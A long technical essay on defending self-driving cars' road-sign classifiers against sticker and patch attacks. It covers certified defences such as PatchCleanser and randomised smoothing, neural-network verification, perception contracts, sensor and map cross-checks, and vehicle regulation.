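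Making a system more cautious can make it easier for an attacker to force an abstention. Suppose a car runs two classifiers and abstains when they disagree, as in Gluch and Goldwasser's conversion. The attacker has to make both return the same wrong label to cause a confident mistake, but only has to fool one to force an abstention. If a sticker has an independent 10 per cent chance of fooling each classifier, it causes a confident mistake at most 1 per cent of the time and an abstention at least 18 per cent of the time.

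The 2020 theorem limits abstentions on unaltered pictures to at most ε* of the batch, so an attacker cannot make the system reject all the other signs by altering a few. There is no such limit for altered pictures. Montasser, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, later described the method as one that might abstain on some "or perhaps even all" of the test examples.

A coverage condition doesn't solve the problem, because it applies only to ordinary signs. The manufacturer has to make a separate promise about availability, with its own perturbation set T(x):

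$$f(x')\neq\bot\quad\text{for every } x'\in T(x)$$

Permission to abstain is useful only if T(x) is smaller than the set of inputs covered by the promise about mistakes. If T(x) contained all of those inputs, the two promises together would require a correct answer on every one. A manufacturer might promise, for example, that no stickers of any size will make the car confidently misread a stop sign that the whole panel can still read, and that the car will always give an answer if the stickers cover less than a fiftieth of the sign. T(x) has to exclude some attacks altogether, such as putting a bag over the sign, because no camera could then read it.

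## What can be proved about a sign classifier

To promise correct answers under attack, rather than only an absence of confident mistakes, a manufacturer needs a proof that covers stickers nobody has tried. For a single sticker of limited size, such a proof exists and takes only a few steps. It produces a certificate, which proves that no change within the perturbation set alters the system's answer for one particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

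The method comes from *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021). The attacker knows the whole system and can replace everything inside one square anywhere in the picture. The defence covers parts of the picture with blank square masks and compares the classifier's answers. Most earlier defences with proofs restricted how much of the picture each part of the network could use, which limited their accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs to about 55 per cent. PatchCleanser works with any classifier and reached 83.9 per cent accuracy on the same collection, where 62.1 per cent of the photographs had certificates against a square covering 2 per cent of the picture. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, still calls it the state of the art for single-label pictures.

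### Masks for every position

A set of masks covers the patch if, wherever the attacker puts it, at least one mask hides all of it. One mask for each position would do, but a square 24 pixels wide has about 40,000 possible positions in a picture 224 pixels wide. Larger masks reduce the number. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, the masks leave no gaps when their width m satisfies

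$$m\ \ge\ p+s-1$$

To see why, take m = p + s − 1 and let the first mask hide pixels 0 to m − 1. A patch that extends past the mask's right edge must start at or after pixel s, where the next mask begins. For example, in a row of six pixels, three masks of width 3, starting at pixels 0, 2 and 3, cover every position of a patch two pixels wide.

The same rule applies to each direction of a two-dimensional picture. A 5-by-5-pixel patch has 784 possible positions in a 32-by-32-pixel road-sign picture. With s = 5, the masks must be 9 pixels wide, and six starting points in each direction are enough, so a grid of 36 masks covers all 784 positions.

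### Two rounds of masking

Covering the patch is not enough, because the system doesn't know which mask has hidden it. It finds out by masking the picture twice.

1. Put each mask on the picture in turn and classify the result. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, note the most common answer. For each mask that gave a different one, leave that mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time. If all the answers for these doubly masked pictures agree, return that answer.
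3. If no dissenting mask passes this test, return the most common answer from the first round.

The certificate depends on a condition that a tester can check on the unaltered picture x with correct label y. For every pair of masks, the classifier must give the right answer when both are in place:

$$f(x\odot m_i\odot m_j)=y\quad\text{for all } m_i,m_j\in M$$

Here M is the set of masks and ⊙ means applying a mask to the picture. With 36 masks, the tester checks 666 masked pictures, 630 with two different masks and 36 with the same mask applied twice. If the classifier is right on all of them, no permitted patch can change the system's answer.

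Suppose the attacker adds a patch to x, and let m* be a mask that hides the whole patch. The altered picture and the original are identical under m*, so the classifier answers y whenever m* is one of the masks.

1. In the first round, m* gives the answer y. If all the first-round answers agree, they agree on y.
2. Suppose a dissenting mask gave a wrong answer. When the system adds m* as the second mask, the answer is y. The doubly masked pictures therefore cannot all agree on the wrong answer, and the system does not return it.
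3. Suppose the most common answer in the first round is wrong. Then m* is a dissenting mask, and every second mask added to it gives y. The system returns y in the second round, and never falls back on the most common answer.

In every case, the classifier outputs y. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker designed the patch, what the network has learned or how much computing power anyone has. As with the arbitrary adversary in cryptography, it limits what the attacker can do but not how he chooses to do it. A patch of 5 by 5 colour pixels has more than 10^180 possible contents at each of its 784 positions, and checking 666 predictions covers them all.

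The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If any of the 666 answers is wrong, the picture has no certificate, but there may still be no patch that fools the system. The defence is also slow when the masks disagree. An ordinary sign usually takes 36 predictions, but an attacked sign can take all 666, which at 30 frames a second is about 20,000 predictions a second for a single sign.

### Certificates for German road signs

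Saxena, Verma and colleagues applied this defence to GTSRB in a November 2026 preprint, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. They used the grid of 36 masks against a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the picture. They tested a small network on pictures 32 pixels wide and ResNet-50, a much larger one, on pictures 128 pixels wide.

With ordinary training, hardly any signs had certificates. The researchers then used what they call mask-aware training, in which they trained the same networks only on pictures with two of the defence's masks in place and chose masks near the centre more often. The proof applies to any classifier, so it remains valid after retraining. The figures are percentages of the same 2,000 test images.

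| | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, mask-aware | Small network, ordinary training | Small network, mask-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered signs, no defence | 99.2 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Unaltered signs, with defence | 96.1 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Certified | 4.8 | 60.0 | 1.7 | 53.5 |
| Attacked signs, no defence | 76.6 | 80.7 | 76.1 | 70.0 |
| Attacked signs, with defence | 74.6 | 85.7 | 72.8 | 80.9 |

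For ResNet-50, certified accuracy rose from 4.8 to 60.0 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered signs under the defence fell from 96.1 to 93.7 per cent. Without mask-aware training, the defence did slightly worse against real patches than no defence, because the classifier often misclassified the masked pictures.

The last two results for the retrained ResNet-50 give a lower and an upper limit on robust accuracy. At least 60.0 per cent of these signs are safe from every permitted patch, and at most 85.7 per cent are, because the attack succeeded on the rest. The upper limit is probably too high, because the attack searched for patches that fool the network on its own, and an attacker who took the masks into account might succeed on more signs.

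The jump from 4.8 per cent also makes mask-aware training look more novel than it is. Saxena and colleagues note that the original PatchCleanser fine-tuned its classifiers with Cutout, which blanks out random squares during training, but their baseline did not use it. A baseline with Cutout might have certified many more signs. Saxena and colleagues also cite *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), which had already improved the defence on other photographs with a training method based on hiding parts of the picture.

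The study used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images, so sampling error alone gives the 60.0 per cent figure a margin of about two percentage points. The researchers trained each network only once per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown. All the patches were digital, which matters less for the certificates than for the attack results, because the certificates allow any content inside the square.

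### Speed limits with the digits hidden

The small network shows why ordinary training fails. It misread about 3 per cent of signs with a single mask near the border of the picture, but between 50 and 59 per cent with one of the four central masks. These can hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, leaving a red ring that could be a 30, a 50 or an 80. One wrong answer out of 666 is enough to lose a certificate, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test had a certificate.

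Part of the problem is that the masks are larger than the patch. Each mask hides 81 pixels to be sure of covering the patch's 25, so a central mask can remove digits that a patch would leave partly visible. A designer could use a 5 by 5 pixel mask for each position, but certifying one picture would then take 784 masks and 307,720 combinations.

The rest of the problem would remain even with smaller masks and better training. Suppose two pictures, a "30" and an "80", differ only inside an area that two patches can together cover. An attacker can start from the "30" and use one patch to copy in part of the "80", or start from the "80" and use the other patch to copy in the remaining part of the "30". Both attacks produce the same picture, so a classifier that always answers must be wrong in one of the two cases. No defence can therefore certify both signs. Two real photographs never match exactly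 outside the digits, but a classifier that used those differences to tell the signs apart would be relying on the background or the lighting.

That is a reason for caution about the retrained networks. Saxena and colleagues write that the central masks force the network to rely on "peripheral cues". For a stop sign, these cues include the octagonal outline, which is a good reason to answer "stop". For a speed limit, they may be fragments of digits at the edge of the mask, or a pattern in the German photographs that a driver would never use and that might not hold on other roads. The study does not report how many of the 651 speed-limit signs gained certificates. The overall figure is consistent with none, because all 1,200 certified signs could be among the 1,349 signs of other kinds.

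It is also doubtful whether a speed-limit certificate guarantees the right property. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels can turn a small "30" into an "80" or completely cover its first digit, and the certificate still requires the classifier to answer 30 in both cases.

For a stop sign, it is reasonable to require that the label stay the same, since a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the picture is unlikely to make people see another sign. For a speed limit sign, abstaining would often be better, because it is the only response that avoids a confident mistake whether the correct label is the original number or the number people see with the patch in place. Manufacturers should therefore report certified accuracy separately for each class of sign.

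### Randomised smoothing

PatchCleanser's proof doesn't apply to faint noise over the whole picture, because no mask can hide it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, deal with that case by adding much stronger noise of their own. The smoothed classifier g makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise ε has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for every colour value:

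$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c]$$

Suppose f gives the most common label with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same label for every picture within an ℓ2 distance of less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies "stop" and 10 per cent "yield". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

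The formula comes from considering the worst possible f. Altering the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that answer "stop" for 90 per cent of the original cloud, the one that loses the most "stop" answers has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For this classifier, a shift of 0.5 lowers the share of "stop" answers from 90 to 61 per cent, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50. Below that distance, "stop" must remain the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone.

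A radius of 0.64 allows a change of about 3 levels out of 255 in every colour value of a 32-by-32 picture. An attacker who concentrates the change in a 5-by-5-pixel patch can alter each value there by about 19 levels, which is too little for a visible sticker. Turning a single pixel from black to white is already a change of 1.7, so this certificate offers almost no protection against an attacker who glues printed stickers to signs.

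The certificate is also statistical, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network and a tester has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. Even if f answers "stop" for all of 1,000 copies, the tester can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence only that p_A is at least 0.993, which limits R to 1.23 when σ is 0.5. Certifying a larger radius requires more copies or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes the picture harder to read. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 had 49 per cent certified accuracy and 67 per cent ordinary accuracy. For the best classifier at a radius of 3, the figures were 12 and 44 per cent.

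### Exact verification of sign networks

Masking and smoothing build a new system around the network, whereas a verification program analyses the network as it is. Given a picture and a limit on how much it may be changed, the program tries either to find a change within that limit that alters the network's answer or to prove that none exists. An exact method always does one or the other, given enough time.

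Researchers have compared such programs every year since 2020 in a contest called VNN-COMP. One of its benchmarks, by Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan, consists of three networks trained on GTSRB. The networks are binarised, meaning all or nearly all of their parameters are +1 or −1, so that they can run on cheap hardware with little power.

| Picture width | Parameters | Accuracy on German signs |
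|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 1,775,264 | 96.45% |
| 48 pixels | 905,120 | 95.28% |
| 30 pixels | 1,005,584 | 81.54% |

Each network comes with three test photographs and five ℓ∞ limits (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably out of 255), which makes 45 questions in all. A program has 480 seconds to answer each question. The networks are small by current standards, as ResNet-50 has about 13 times as many parameters as the largest.

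*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) reports that only four of the seven programs in the 2023 contest produced results on these networks. Two years later, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still listed the benchmark in the extended track, for problems that fewer than half the teams had voted to include. The latest results, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), list it in the regular track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in that track, proving that the property held in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. These totals cover 24 benchmarks, including aircraft collision warnings and malware detection, so they don't give a success rate for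 signs.

Exact verification of harder networks still takes a lot of computing. One contributor to the contest ran α,β-CROWN on six networks trained to make proofs easier, and 2,994 of 60,000 questions remained unanswered after up to 1,000 seconds on each. On CIFAR-10, the better of the two networks trained for the usual limit of 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 35.49 per cent and an ordinary accuracy of only 57.19 per cent.

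Guarantees about physical conditions are also hard to prove. One benchmark tests whether an indoor object keeps its label when the camera moves, but only for movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A car's camera moves much further than that between two frames.

The proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. Some errors are hard to rule out even in principle, because many programs analyse the network as if its arithmetic were exact, while the hardware that runs it rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for programs to supply their proofs so that others can check them.

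### What the car can know

For a defended system D, a certificate against patches states that

$$D(x')=y\quad\text{for every } x'\in S(x)$$

Here x is one unaltered picture with a known label y, and S(x) is one perturbation set. The certificate uses the corrupted-instance definition because it compares the classifier's answer with the original label. If y is wrong, the certificate guarantees the wrong answer.

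On the road, the car receives only x′, not x or y. If the tester could have certified the sign, the answer is right despite the sticker. If the sign is among the other 40 per cent, the sticker may have changed the answer. The car has no way to determine which case applies. Xiang and colleagues say explicitly that they do not aim to guarantee the answer for individual images "in the wild". Certified accuracy is an estimate for signs in general, and an attacker who can choose the sign will look for one without a certificate.

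The car can still run all 666 predictions on the picture it receives. If they are all "stop", no sticker of the permitted size has changed the answer. Removing a sticker is itself a change inside one square, so the same proof, with x′ in place of x, shows that the system would also have answered "stop" without the sticker. This doesn't show whether the answer is correct or whether the clean picture had a certificate.

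If a car abstained whenever the 666 predictions disagreed, no permitted sticker could turn a correct reading into a confident mistake, even on signs without certificates. But with the retrained ResNet-50, the car would abstain on more than a third of ordinary signs. An attacker could also force it to abstain on many others, since the sticker only has to make one prediction disagree with the rest.

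All of this assumes that the sticker is no larger than the designer expected, which the car cannot check from the picture. It also assumes that the sticker changes no pixels outside the square, but a bright sticker can change the camera's exposure and so alter every pixel. Each photograph needs its own certificate, because the sign's size and position in the frame change as the car moves forward.

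## From reading the sign to driving safely

Someone who wants cars to drive through a stop sign can knock it over instead of putting stickers on it, as Gilmer and colleagues illustrate with a photograph of a knocked-over sign. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats even a perfect classifier because the sign is no longer visible to the camera. Wind can also knock signs over, and some junctions lack a stop sign they ought to have. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car must cope with missing signs even if it reads every visible one correctly.

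If a car coped with missing signs, an attacker would gain nothing by hiding one, which is a reason to state the guarantee for the vehicle instead of the classifier f. The promise "the car never enters this junction without stopping" doesn't mention pictures or labels, and under it a missed sign, a misread sign and a knocked-over sign are all the same failure. An engineer can work backwards from what the car must do to what its perception must provide.

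### Misreadings that matter

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, state the requirement for a whole car with an automatic emergency brake. The car must stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle at every moment of a drive of length T:

$$\lVert x_{\text{car}}(t)-x_{\text{obstacle}}(t)\rVert\ \ge\ 2\quad\text{for every } t\in[0,T]$$

A classifier's error counts only if it leads the car to break this rule. To find such errors, they first analyse the car with two simple stand-ins for the classifier:

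1. Assume that the classifier is always right, and find the situations in which the car keeps the rule.
2. Assume that it is always wrong, and again find the situations in which the car keeps the rule.
3. Take the situations that are safe in step 1 but not in step 2. Search only these for pictures that the real classifier misreads, and check whether each misreading makes the car break the rule.

If a junction's sign has been knocked over, step 1 fails, and the car drives through even if the classifier f is perfect.

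In one test of a standard network, the search found two pictures of another car that the network misread. The car in the first was too far away to be a hazard, but the car in the second was slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to cause a violation. An ordinary accuracy score would count both errors equally.

Step 2 is not pessimistic enough for a security property. A stop-sign classifier that is always wrong reports a stop sign wherever there is none, so the car would brake on the empty road and never reach the junction at speed. The analysis would then class the junction as safe whatever the classifier does, even though a classifier that is wrong only at the junction would send the car straight through. To cover attacks, step 2 would have to let the attacker choose the classifier's answer at every moment.

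Dreossi and colleagues also tried to repair a classifier with the failures they found. They trained a small network to spot a cow on the road in a driving simulator, and it was 95 per cent accurate on test pictures. They then found positions and colours of the obstacle that led to a collision, and retrained the network with pictures it had misread. The retrained network was about 92 per cent accurate on validation pictures. The car still hit the obstacle, but at a lower speed because it started braking earlier. That is an improvement, although both versions fail under a rule that forbids all collisions.

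### Eighty-eight chances to read a sign

A worked example shows what a vehicle-level rule requires of the camera. A car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h, which is 13.9 metres per second. It takes half a second to react and then brakes gently at 3 m/s². The distance it needs is

$$d=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}=13.9\times0.5+\frac{13.9^2}{2\times3}\approx 39\ \text{m}$$

If the sign is legible from 80 metres, the car has 41 metres to read it. It covers that distance in 2.9 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second records 88 frames. The car must have identified the stop sign by the last of those frames. Earlier misreadings do no harm if the car corrects them in time, nor do later ones if it keeps braking.

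The number of usable frames falls quickly with speed.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Frames available from 80 m |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 16 m | 231 |
| 50 km/h | 39 m | 88 |
| 70 km/h | 73 m | 11 |
| 80 km/h | 93 m | 0 |

The car has to combine the classifier's outputs for the 88 frames. If it braked after a single "stop" output, a classifier that mistook other signs for stop signs in 1 per cent of frames would make it brake at 59 per cent of those signs, assuming independent errors. A majority vote is safer. If errors were independent, even a mediocre classifier that misread 10 per cent of frames would be good enough, because its chance of misreading at least half of the 88 frames would be less than 1 in 10^19.

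An attacker's sticker stays on the sign in every frame. If it makes f output "yield" at every distance from 80 metres to 39, all 88 votes are wrong. More generally, if the classifier misreads a share q of signs in every frame, the car will fail on at least that share of signs, however many frames it collects.

Accuracy per frame doesn't determine q. Suppose a classifier misreads 3 frames in 1,000. Voting removes almost all of these errors if they are scattered over all the signs, but none if the classifier misreads the same 3 signs out of 1,000 in every frame. A manufacturer therefore has to report errors per sign as well as per frame. An attacker will try to increase the number of signs that are always misread.

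Frames taken near the sign come too late for the car to stop. Wang's group found that stickers seldom prevent a system from recognising a stop sign at close range, but a car doing 50 km/h that first reads the sign at ten metres has three metres left after its half-second delay. Stopping in that distance would take a deceleration of more than 3 g, about four times what tyres can manage on dry asphalt. A test that averages over the whole approach still counts correct readings from these late frames.

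#### A test with a deadline

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built around this deadline at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a simulator, a car drives towards a stop sign at 30 mph, and the researchers average five standard detectors' confidence that they see the sign. The average must reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign, the paper's stopping distance for a dry road, and must stay above 0.75 from then on.

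In clear weather with nothing in the way, the detectors passed easily. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, their average confidence was close to zero at 25.55 metres and did not exceed 0.75 until the car was within about 13.5 metres.

The result for an altered sign shows how errors cluster. The researchers changed the sign's colour, contrast and texture and tested it in clear weather. Average confidence was about 0.65 when the car was more than 34 metres away, fell to about 0.15 at 31.55 metres, and recovered only to about 0.40 by the stopping distance. At the low point the five detectors largely agreed, so a car that ran all five and took a vote would still have missed the sign there.

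The deadline is generous because the formula assumes that the car brakes with all the grip dry asphalt provides, although Vassilev and colleagues describe the stop as comfortable. With the one-second reaction time from their worked example, a car braking at 3 m/s² from 30 mph would need about 43 metres. On wet asphalt, their formula gives about 51 metres. The test still uses a fixed list of altered and obstructed signs, even though the pass mark now depends on what the car needs.

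### Contracts between perception and control

A perception contract states which errors the car can tolerate in each situation. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) start from a controller that they can prove safe when its perception is perfect. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true at every step, such as "the car is inside its lane". They then ask how wrong the perception can be before the controller's response breaks the invariant. For example, a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge.

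Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write a contract as two conditions. Let s be the car's true state (its position, speed and so on), e the conditions outside, such as weather, and h(s, e) what the perception system reports. R is a set of safe states, and M(s) is the set of reports that the contract allows in state s. In slightly adapted notation, the conditions are

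$$h(s,e)\in M(s)\quad\text{for every } s\in R,\ e\in E$$

$$\text{next}(s,y)\in R\quad\text{for every } s\in R,\ y\in M(s)$$

where next(s, y) is the state that follows when the controller acts on the report y. The first condition requires the perception system to keep the contract under all the conditions in E. The second requires that the car stays safe as long as it does.

For the stop sign, a contract could allow any report while the car is 60 metres away, because the car still has time to correct a mistake. In the last frame before the car reaches 39 metres, the contract would allow only "stop", unless the car is already braking.

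Engineers can prove the second condition with existing tools, because it concerns only the controller and a model of how the car moves. Astorga and colleagues say that nobody can formally prove the first condition, since there is no formal description of which pictures correspond to which real situations, so the evidence for it has to come from tests. The team derived contracts from images for a lane-following electric vehicle and for a farm robot that drives between crop rows, and reports that the contracts also fitted images from later runs well.

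The set E determines whether a contract covers attacks. If E contains only weather and lighting, the contract does not cover them. If E also contains every sticker that covers up to a tenth of a sign's face, the first condition becomes the robustness claim that was so hard to prove in earlier sections. That claim must still be established, but only for the distances at which a misreading matters.

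*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generalises Astorga's contracts by working out E instead of assuming it. The method looks for the range of conditions in which a vision-based system stays stable, meaning that it settles towards its target. The paper applies it to automated aircraft landing under different lighting. A car manufacturer could use such a result to decide when the system should refuse to drive, although an attacker can still act when conditions are good.

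#### Acting on the worst possibility

On the road, the car has the report y but not the true state s. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract to estimate which states could have produced the report. They then choose the riskiest of these and make the car act as if it were the true state.

The test used a simulated car that had to keep its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With two standard networks for perception, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies, and left its lane or hit the other vehicle in the remaining 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and added an average of 2.8 per cent to the time those drives took.

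The theorem behind the method guarantees safety as long as the estimated set always contains the true state. The researchers learned these sets from about 5,000 examples, and the sets contained the true state for 91.2 per cent of the test data. They attribute the 12 remaining unsafe scenarios to cases where the set missed the true state. An attacker would look for such cases, but the experiments varied only the road, weather and controller.

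Applying the method to road signs shows how much a single camera can achieve. If stickers can make the classifier read a stop sign as a yield sign, a report of "yield" could come from either sign, so the car has to assume the riskier case and stop at every yield sign. Someone can also knock a stop sign over, so a report of "no sign" could come from a stop-sign junction, and the car has to stop at every junction. These stops are safe in one sense, but they give an attacker the stopped traffic he might have wanted from forcing the classifier to abstain. The car can avoid them only if the manufacturer assumes a weaker attacker or the car has evidence from a source other than the sign.

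#### Errors on the cautious side

*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) combines a limited adversary with a vehicle's controller. It starts from randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of a picture, and gives each label a set of safe alternatives. If the weather is sunny, for example, a prediction of rain is safe because it only makes the controller more careful. The certificate allows the label to change, as long as the new label is in the safe set.

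This lets a system provably withstand larger attacks. Suppose a classifier labels 60 per cent of the noisy copies of a speed-limit sign "50", 30 per cent "30" and 10 per cent "80", with noise of standard deviation 0.5. An ordinary certificate has to rule out a change to "30", which gives a radius of 0.19. If "30" counts as a safe reading of a 50 sign, the certificate has to rule out only "80", and the radius doubles to 0.38.

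Yang and colleagues pass the certified prediction to a controller designed to work for every road condition that the prediction allows. Their case study is about steering on roads with uncertain grip. Signs might need more care, because a car that suddenly slows to 30 where everyone else is doing 50 may be hit from behind. The certificate also covers only attacks that keep the change to the whole picture within an ℓ2 limit, which a visible sticker easily exceeds.

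### Checking the evidence

Another way to protect the car is to have a monitor, a small, trustworthy program that checks every decision before the car acts on it. But the monitor needs information about what is on the road. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that a monitor with its own perception can't be simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to prevent accidents, and tolerant enough to avoid braking unnecessarily, all at once. A simple obstacle detector either stops for snowflakes or misses a motorcycle, and a detector that can tell them apart is too complicated to verify.

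Their monitor therefore has no perception system. The main controller, which may use any neural network, must submit evidence that its next action is safe, and the monitor only checks that evidence. They call the evidence a certificate, but it is not a proof about a classifier. For example, to drive straight on, the controller submits readings from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Each reading shows that a beam reached a certain point unobstructed. If these points all lie beyond the stopping distance and are close enough together, no obstacle wider and taller than the gaps between them can be in the way.

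The researchers built this for a one-tenth-scale model car and used confetti as snow. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the remaining readings. When the researchers made the controller wrongly ignore plastic cables representing fallen branches, the missing readings left a gap and the monitor did not let the car continue. The monitor is 32 lines long, short enough for them to prove correct by hand. The controller has 2,162 lines, most of them in two general-purpose libraries.

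Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically so that a faulty or malicious controller can't invent them. This doesn't protect against an altered sign, because a genuine photograph of a stop sign covered in stickers would still carry a valid signature. Jackson and colleagues explicitly include the sensors among the parts that the monitor has to trust. It's also hard to say what evidence could show that a junction has *no* stop sign, because a junction whose sign had been removed would look the same.

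The approach works better if the vehicle's rule is about collisions instead of signs. The rule could require the controller to submit readings showing that nothing is approaching on the crossing road before the car enters a junction. A car moving off from a standstill might need three seconds to get across, and traffic at 50 km/h covers 42 metres in that time, so the readings would have to reach at least that far in both directions. Where buildings block the view, the car would have to slow down until it could see. This rule would make the car much safer at a junction with a knocked-over sign, but the car would also slow down at many junctions where it has right of way. It might still break the law by failing to stop at a stop sign when the road was clear.

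### Maps and other sensors

A map gives the car evidence that an attacker can't change with a sticker. If the map shows a stop sign at the next junction, the car can stop there even when the sign is covered, altered or lying on the ground. The simplest cautious policy is to stop if either the camera detects a stop sign or the map shows one.

| Camera | Map | Possible explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
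| Stop sign | Stop sign | A genuine sign | Stop |
| No stop sign | Stop sign | A hidden or fallen sign, or an outdated map | Stop |
| Stop sign | No stop sign | A new or temporary sign, or a fake | Stop |
| No stop sign | No stop sign | No sign, or a hidden sign that the map lacks | Drive on |

This policy is good at defeating attacks that hide signs but does nothing against fakes, since the car can't dismiss a sign just because the map lacks it. Vassilev and colleagues note that stop signs can appear near roadworks and school buses, which no stored map would show, and that maps may not update at once. The memory in some commercial cars also makes signs harder to hide but leaves them easy to fake.

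An attacker can make two sources of evidence more likely to fail together, even if their failures are otherwise independent. Suppose stickers hide a stop sign from the camera half the time, and the map lacks 1 per cent of stop signs. At a junction chosen at random, both fail with a probability of 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5 per cent. But if the attacker finds a sign that the map lacks, perhaps one that went up last week, his success rate at that junction is back to 50 per cent.

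Using the map also requires the car to know where it is. Vassilev's group warn that a car's estimate of its position can drift, which can lead it to miss signs or report false ones. An attacker who can falsify satellite-navigation signals might cause this error deliberately. One who can alter the map could remove signs for a whole fleet at once, which takes more skill than knocking over a sign but does far more damage.

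Other sensors add limited protection. A second camera would photograph the same stickers, so it might make the same mistake. LiDAR measures shape, so at close range it might recognise an octagonal plate whatever is stuck to its face, but it can't distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign, because both are round. Heavy rain interferes with LiDAR, and glare and fog interfere with cameras, so bad weather can weaken both at once.

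### What the rules require

Regulators can tell manufacturers which threats to consider, or they can specify how the finished car must perform. UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, mostly takes the first approach. It requires a manufacturer to have a cybersecurity management system and to assess the risks to each vehicle type. Annex 5 lists threats the assessment must cover, such as attacks on the manufacturer's servers, corrupted software updates and false satellite-navigation messages.

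Several of these threats concern the independent evidence a car might use to check a sign. One entry also covers tampering with what a sensor measures, for example with a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. The list as adopted in 2020 has no entry for altered road signs.

Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to consider any relevant risk, including those it doesn't list, so an approval authority could reasonably ask about sticker attacks on road signs, which researchers have been publishing since 2017. But the regulation does not state what the car must still do once somebody has put stickers on a sign, so it doesn't define a security property for sign recognition.

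EU Delegated Regulation 2021/1958 sets the technical requirements for intelligent speed assistance, which shows the speed limit and alerts the driver or slows the car when it is going too fast. All new cars in the EU have needed this system since July 2024. Manufacturers may use a camera, a map or both to determine the limit. The approval test includes driving on public roads, where the system must show the right limit for a required share of the distance.

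This requirement specifies results and leaves the method to the manufacturer. But it measures average performance on ordinary roads. A system could pass by a wide margin and still misread a particular altered sign every time, because no one alters the signs on the test route. The risk is lower than in a driverless car, because the driver can override the system and remains responsible for the speed.

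The usual benchmark for automated vehicles is a competent and careful human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". If regulators judge this as an average, a car with fewer accidents overall could meet it despite failing at every stop sign with a certain sticker. If they judge it case by case, the car must stop wherever a careful driver would have stopped, including at any altered stop sign that people can still read. This test might also cover a knocked-over sign, if a careful driver would have recognised the junction and slowed down. It would not cover a 30 sign convincingly repainted as an 80, where the visible limit differs from the legal one. The phrase "level of safety" fits the average better than the case-by-case test.

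UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is closer to the case-by-case standard. An active system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. After years of published attacks, a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that altered signs are unforeseeable. But the regulation covers motorway-like roads, which have no stop signs.

The UN forum for vehicle regulations planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. New UN regulations normally enter into force at least six months after adoption, so this one could not bind manufacturers before the end of 2026. The regulation centres on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A manufacturer could include a perception contract in its safety case and state which attacks the set E contains, but it is unclear whether approval authorities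 would require this.

Industry standards divide the problem by cause. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design has limits, and excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering. If a car misses a stop sign, the failure comes under ISO 21448 when snow hides the sign and under ISO/SAE 21434 when an attacker hides it.

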